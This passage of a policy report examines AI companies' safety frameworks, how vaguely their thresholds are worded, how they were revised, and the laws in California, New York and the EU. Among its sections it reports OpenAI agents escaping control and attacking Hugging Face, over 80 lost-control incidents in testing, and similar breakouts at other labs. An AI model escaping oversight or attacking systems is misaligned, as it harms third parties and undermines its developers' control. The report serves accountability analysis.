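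The gap is widest in governance. G42 has a risk committee and promises a yearly outside audit, OpenAI has a standing group that advises its leaders on safety, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. None of this needs new science, yet few of the other companies have anything similar. Even the combined best reaches only 39% on measuring risk and deciding how much to accept, but the companies can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to do that well.

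Copying may be harder than it looks, though. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five with the most capable models, and a company whose models are far from any threshold can promise a lot while giving up little.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which was central to the promise at Seoul. A complete definition needs one number for how bad the harm would be and another for how likely it is. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company combines the two. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not specify what probability of this would be too high. xAI sets its line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, also without a probability. An outsider could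 be sure that a model had crossed such a line only after the harm had happened.

Thresholds for what a model can do are not much clearer. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them. Many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", much as the ministers did at Seoul.

These scores rate the frameworks as written, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework promises. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The scores also don't show whether a promise is adequate, because a company gets credit for a clear threshold even if it is far too high.

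Marking also involves judgement. SaferAI chose the criteria and their weights, and it helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. The order of the companies therefore doesn't mean much. The low scores overall are more informative, even though Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Only a very generous marker would raise the median of 18% close to 50%.

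### The second postponement

Stelling and colleagues also use the term "deferred specification", mainly for safeguards that a company promises to develop when it needs them. They argue that it "limits what can be assessed before risks materialize". If a company lists its safeguards two years ahead, critics can challenge them and engineers can test whether they work. If it promises only to have suitable safeguards by then, nobody can examine them until the model exists, when the company has already paid for it and wants to sell it.

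The frameworks tend to lack detail at the most dangerous level. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version SaferAI marked, describes safeguards in detail for the company's second safety level and mostly as general outcomes for the third. It sets no standard for the fourth. G42 defines its measures against misuse for three of its four levels. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and described the security measures in detail only for High.

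One of OpenAI's models reached the level where the company's framework had a gap. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework because its new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI described the safeguards that a Critical model needs. Outsiders thus had only weeks between learning that OpenAI might have such a model and learning how the company would protect it.

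OpenAI did apply its own label, and Constantin puts the overhead of the resulting monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The company has also kept adding rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, but OpenAI called them an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. By November it required a review before staff could use a research model, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These rules may be better than the old ones, but OpenAI wrote them when it already had the dangerous model.

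The frameworks describe safeguards against misuse more vaguely than ordinary security. Amazon names the encryption standards that protect its models, but no company sets a measurable target for resisting *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A company could promise, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts will succeed. The frameworks are weakest on models that escape their developers' control. The median score for safeguards there is 6%, and companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

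Even where the terms are clear, the people who want to release the model usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, though a board committee can reverse them. Seven of the 12 companies don't mention internal audit of their AI risk management, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The highest score for pausing development when safeguards fail is 50%. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

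### One threshold from wording to consequence

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which shows what such a clause does in practice. The danger is that models could help build better models so quickly that every other threat arrives before anyone is prepared.

In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant the growth of abilities, according to its published list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

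The version in force since July has more conditions, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the baseline pace of progress, which is roughly the pace before AI contributed much. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. A single model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost.

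Whether a company has crossed the threshold can depend on how its earlier pace of progress is estimated. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability, which puts the threshold at 20 points. A gain of 19.7 points is 1.97 times the old pace, just below the threshold. But if someone else estimates the old pace at 9.5 points, the same gain is 2.07 times as fast, and the company has crossed it. People could also disagree about how much of the gain came from AI.

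The real disagreement was about as narrow. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the risk of catastrophe from the July models low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and judged from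 its public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. The final decision belongs to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. On 10 November 2026 the company disclosed in its stock market prospectus that it had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is going.

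The clause does not require a halt. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, fund ambitious security research, test its models' motives systematically, and publish reports on all this with an outside review. Version 3.0 also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as a convincing argument that not even a team backed by a major state could use the model to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

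Anthropic would breach its policy if, for instance, it failed to keep the logs or published a heavily censored report on such a model without an outside review. Crossing the threshold would not itself be a breach. Proving that the company had recognised too late that the threshold had been crossed would be much harder, because the clause depends on the company's own judgement. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened.

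Outsiders can check whether the reports appear. METR saw far more, but could publish only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate for this subject, but the removal leaves the public with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it. Zinner notes that the prospectus also doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

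The clause was of some use because it made the company estimate a number, gave METR something definite to dispute, and led to a disclosure that investors and critics could read. But the clause did not require the biggest sacrifice that followed. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The policy gave nobody the power to demand this delay, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its progress is satisfactory.

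The most specific capability threshold that Stelling and colleagues quote covers a similar danger. It comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the threshold | Progress at twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly causing much of the gain | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" |
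| What is still open | The baseline, AI's share of the gain, and how to judge expected progress | What counts as a generation, and how many months |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, with advice from a safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
| What must follow | Logging, security research, testing and reports | At its Critical thresholds, the company will "halt further development" |
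| What outsiders can check | Whether reports and reviews appear | Release dates, but not how long the work took inside the company |

OpenAI gave an example of a generation, the step from its o1 model to o3, which makes its clause easier to apply. If that kind of step took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be two months. OpenAI also attached a stronger consequence, but its threshold is much harder to reach, since a company that doubled its old pace would still be far short of five times. The faster pace also has to last for several months, so OpenAI would already have been building models at that rate for months before this test required it to stop, which could be too late.

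### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several companies promise less if their competitors are careless. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack, so a model that matches a rival's may not meet it. Google DeepMind measures some of its thresholds against models that are already widely available. OpenAI lets itself judge its safeguards by competitors' practices.

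Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it promised to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

This reasoning makes sense for one company at a time. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a toxin, a second chatbot that refuses prevents little harm. But the reasoning causes problems when every company uses it. Suppose three companies each block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and one of them slips to 90. The other two can then drop to 90 as well, and each can truthfully argue that it has added little risk. If the first company later repairs its safeguards, the dangerous answers are still available from the other two. It also has less reason to repair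 them, because it can make the same argument.

Stelling and colleagues raise this concern but also report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points are right, and together they are the strongest argument for a shared threshold, which governments never set.

A clause of this kind is also harder to enforce. An outsider would have to know what competitors' models can do and how well they are protected, and often even the company doesn't know. Anthropic admits as much in version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced the old clause with commitments for three situations:

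- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

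The commitments to delay therefore apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when all its rivals are careful. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worried the company enough to change the policy.

Both leading American companies now want common rules instead. In late November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. But OpenAI postponed deciding the exact threshold and the test, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation to slow development but rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He also describes some first voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". A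 month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay suggests that he was a little too pessimistic.

### How the companies rewrote their promises

The companies at Seoul kept the right to change their approach if they explained why. The table shows some of the changes since then, drawn mostly from Anthropic's documents and from Stelling and colleagues.

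| Company and date | Earlier version | Later version | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The third-level security standard did not have to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It does not have to stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | None in its short notice, which calls this "a minor revision" |
| xAI, August 2025 | The February draft promised outside testing of safeguards and said what xAI "would" do | No promise of outside testing, and "may" throughout | No clear reason |
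| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for speeding up AI research: "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company "will" update its safety case | It "may" do so "if deemed necessary" | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No allowance for competitors' risks | The extra risk compared with competitors can justify a release | No clear reason |
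| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would pause if it lacked the necessary safeguards | It plans safeguards of its own and recommends stronger ones to the industry | One company cannot make AI safe if others carry on |
| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Detailed security measures for High models only | Rules for a Critical model, and safety documents during training; framework in progress | Astra was close to the Critical threshold |

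The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included a team effort to find new kinds of risk, because the company thought its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI had already dropped this process in the version that SaferAI marked. That version has five criteria for deciding which risks to track, including that a risk must be measurable, which is hard to show for a danger that nobody has yet identified.

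Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause drew by far the most criticism. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In version 3.0, the company argued that if it paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It said this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that the company gave Business Insider a plainer explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

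The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A LessWrong commenter on the post replied that the policy had read as unconditional, and that if the promise had depended on competitors all along, Anthropic could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's promises were worth anything.

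The warning existed, so Anthropic was within its rights. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, and anyone who relied on it before 2026 was counting on it in that situation.

The new policy gives outsiders fewer grounds for insisting that Anthropic stop, but it also requires the company to publish more. Anthropic must report on the risks of its models every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments" but grades itself on them in public. In October 2026 it announced that it had met one almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

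### How to tell learning from weakening

The companies reply that they knew too little when they made their early promises. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 of its policy that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. In the policy itself, the company wrote that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, and that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. That flexibility is a problem if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the text.

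The reply is sometimes clearly right. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further tests instead. Other researchers could use evidence to dispute that claim about the danger. But when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued only that pausing would not help if competitors continued, not that unsafe models had turned out to be less dangerous. It may be right, but this is a judgement about competitors that the company could have made in 2023.

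Timing is another clue, because a company gains little by correcting a threshold that its models are far below. xAI looks worst in this respect. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It also replaced its threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers, two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. But it had already begun writing the extra risk reports that crossing the threshold would have called for, so it avoided less than the timing suggests.

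Honest corrections should also loosen some rules and tighten others, since some early rules will have been too strict and others too lax. Anthropic has done both, which counts in its favour. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between evaluations to six months after missing the old deadline by three days, but in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind's revision did not only loosen its rules either, since the new version covers more kinds of danger than any other framework in SaferAI's study.

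Replacing a number with a phrase is harder to defend. If Google DeepMind had learned that doubling the pace of research was the wrong threshold, it could have chosen a better figure. Because the new wording refers to "historical rates" instead, nobody can tell whether the speed-up Anthropic reported a year later would cross the threshold.

A dated list of changes, with reasons, would let outsiders apply these tests. Stelling and colleagues found neither a list nor reasons accompanying the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic keeps such a list and publishes marked-up copies of most of its recent versions. It lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, which it rewrote completely, though it did publish its reasons at length.

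## What changes when a law requires the framework?

A law can add an official who judges compliance and a penalty for failing, two parts of accountability that the Seoul promise lacked. California can now fine a large AI developer that fails to publish a safety framework or breaks the one it has published, and New York has passed a similar law. But both states let the company write the framework, so the company still sets the standard it has to meet. The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing duties that apply whatever the company has written.

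These places are exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

### How the framework became a legal document

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than the one California later enacted. Written by the state senator Scott Wiener, it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their most advanced models from causing catastrophes. Newsom also convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Wiener used their recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53, into a disclosure duty for the largest AI companies, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Lobbying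 by the technology industry had already weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including their thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue for fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

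The duty to comply is the biggest change from the Seoul commitments. A company that ignored its own framework drew criticism from non-profits in 2025, but doing so now breaks the law in California. Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI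 law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Those duties began on 2 August 2025. A code of practice sets out the details, and its safety chapter requires a framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers and can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to withdraw a model.

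| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The company's own framework, on ten required subjects | The company's own framework | Duties in the Act, with detail in the code and the company's framework |
| Information | Public framework and model reports; incident reports to the state | Public framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office, which can demand more |
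| Judge | The attorney general brings a case and a court decides | A state office oversees developers; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, subject to the EU's courts |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

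The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe the EU €300 million, or 3% of that turnover. California's maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it, though a company could commit several violations.

### The advantage of a vague framework

Suppose two companies in California each test a new model for three weeks and then release it. The first promised in its framework that an outside laboratory would test every model for four weeks, while the second promised only to test its models "as appropriate". The public faces the same risk in both cases, but only the first company has clearly broken the law. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks therefore gives a cautious company a reason to keep its commitments vague.

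A company's expected fine per release is the chance that it breaches its clause, multiplied by the chance that the state can prove the breach, multiplied by the amount of the fine. Suppose both companies cut their tests short on one release in ten, and the fine is always $1 million. If the state could prove a breach of the precise clause nine times in ten, the first company's expected fine would be $90,000 per release. If it could prove a breach of the vague clause one time in a hundred, the second company's would be $1,000.

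Neither sum would trouble a company of that size, so the fine by itself gives it little reason either to write its framework vaguely or to test carefully. A public lawsuit probably worries companies more, because it takes up their time and damages their reputation, and a finding against them may help other people who want to sue. But these harms also depend on whether someone can prove a breach, which gives companies another reason to write vaguely.

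In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyberattacks, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against such a model acting outside its developer's control. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

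The Midas Project's next accusation relied on a much more specific promise. In its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for regulators published in May, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its reports on the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no such ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

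The second accusation is stronger, because anyone can see that ratings are missing. OpenAI may have assigned ratings without publishing them, which the attorney general could find out but a watchdog cannot. Neither accusation has led to a publicly known fine. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If OpenAI had promised only to consider the four risks, he would have had little basis for a complaint.

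Some companies have responded to the law by keeping two documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI told Forlini that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. This arrangement can be sensible, because a company can experiment with ambitious promises in one document without risking a fine each time it changes them. But the promises people care about most may then be in the document that the state has the least power to enforce.

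### Which rules make vagueness less attractive?

California's list of ten subjects stops a company from leaving any of them out of its framework. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each one, and a company can describe its approach to thresholds without stating a threshold.

The duty to report on each model is more useful. Even if a company promises little in its framework, it has to summarise what it assessed and what it found, and readers can compare that with what its competitors did. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a company is following its framework. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It works best against companies that say a lot, because they make more statements that could be shown to be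 false.

A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to explain why they loosened their frameworks. They could still have replaced a number with a phrase, as long as they gave a reason.

Employees are another safeguard, because they know what a vague clause meant in practice and whether managers ignored it. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments had narrowed this group. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may not qualify.

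The EU's code deals with the wording directly by requiring developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four kinds of risk that the code requires developers to consider, so the specific promise that the Midas Project used in California probably came from European rules.

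More important, the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks does not depend on what a company writes in its framework. A thin framework gives California less to enforce, but in the EU it leaves the company with less evidence that it has met its legal duty, and the AI Office can tell it to do better. At least on paper, this gives companies a reason to write fuller frameworks. They still define their own levels and decide which risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has been able to fine them only since August. No one will know how demanding the office is until it has rejected a few frameworks.

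SB 1047 would also have judged companies by an outside standard, reasonable care, and the first version of the RAISE Act by another, unreasonable risk. The two governors preferred laws that rely on what the companies write. The American Enterprise Institute defends that choice, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty of care, which doesn't need rewriting whenever a new model comes out.

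### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. He based the case on older laws, though it looks like an obvious test of SB 53. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a statute on public nuisance, not SB 53.

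California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The agents reached five customer datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the attack also fell outside the law's enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

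The complaint does cite OpenAI's own policies, but as evidence that the company misled people. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices, which may include safety promises that a company knows it isn't keeping. It also prohibits unlawful practices, which allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case.

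Suing under general laws partly avoids the problem of vague frameworks, because a court can decide that an experiment endangered the public without reading any company policy. But the claim about misleading statements gives companies another reason to promise less, since OpenAI would be harder to accuse of deception if it had never described its safeguards.

Bonta's investigation has already produced information that watchdogs could not get. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company then acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint alleges that OpenAI otherwise supplied little more than public material and redacted messages.

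OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it was watching.

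The penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, which might greatly raise the total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. An order to change its testing would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

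Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have turned to the Unfair Competition Law too. In November four of them, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Courts have not yet decided whether such statements help to prove an unfair practice. If they do, companies that speak frankly about danger will be giving plaintiffs evidence to use against them.

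### Laws postpone their details too

Like the ministers at Seoul, the EU's legislators left much of the detail for later. The AI Act requires developers of frontier models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the method to the code of practice. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan, it relies on technical standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law.

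The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it late, on 10 July, but still about three weeks before the duties began. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August. This gave a reason to finish both to drafters who wanted to influence the result and to companies that preferred the code to rules from the Commission.

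The technical standards were much later. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025, but the work ran into 2026, when the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties. It said companies would face higher costs if they had to comply without standards or guidance, and that many member states had been slow to appoint supervisory authorities. At first it wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty and don't reward further delay.

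| | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The postponement did not cover the duties for frontier models, so the companies' frameworks are still subject to the original timetable.

By default, the Act's duties would have begun on the original date even without the standards, and companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply. That default put pressure on the drafters, but it was so unpleasant for everyone else that legislators removed it before it could apply. The Commission's reserve power over the code was a more believable threat, because using it would have given companies a rulebook.

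The EU was also late with details, but to change its deadlines it had to propose an amendment, debate it in public and get it through Parliament and the Council, and the new dates are binding on everyone. When the ministers' threshold proposals failed to appear in Paris, nobody had to explain why.

California also has choices to make as it puts SB 53 into practice. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that these choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of the most important is how precise a framework has to be. The attorney general or a court could decide that a framework too vague to break does not satisfy the duty to publish one, which would give developers much less reason to write a vague one.

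### The proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would therefore settle who judges and what the strongest consequence is, which the summit texts never did. None would override stronger state laws.

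The federal proposals leave the standard itself more open. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so much would depend on what the regulator asks for. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but would not itself require any. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

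Schiff's approach has one advantage if the details come late. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model while people are still arguing about what its framework means. Schiff's approval requirement would make the developer wait for the regulator's decision, unless the law set a deadline after which silence counted as approval. Having to wait would give companies a strong reason to want a clear standard quickly, but also a reason to lobby for an easy one.

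## When is it sensible to leave terms open, and when does it defeat accountability?

Leaving a term open is sensible when waiting should produce a better one and someone has the authority to settle it if the parties cannot. It defeats accountability when only an agreement between the parties can settle the term and nothing happens if they fail to reach one.

Open terms are common in law and often work well. Drivers must take reasonable care and shops must sell goods of satisfactory quality, though nobody has written down what either phrase requires in every case. If people disagree, a court decides. The AI summits had no court to settle such disagreements, so the usual arguments for open terms may not apply to them.

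### Obligation, precision and delegation

In 2000 the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and four colleagues proposed three measures of how closely an international agreement resembles law. *Obligation* is how firmly the parties are bound. *Precision* is how far the rules "unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe" (quoted in Canfil 2026, *Convergent Flexibility*). *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given outsiders to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

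An agreement can score high on one measure, such as how binding it is, and low on another, such as precision. The duty to drive carefully is binding but imprecise, and lawmakers leave courts to decide what it means. An industry standard for screw threads is extremely precise, but usually no law requires manufacturers to follow it. California's SB 53 made the companies' frameworks binding and left disputes about them to a court, but let each company decide how precise its own framework would be.

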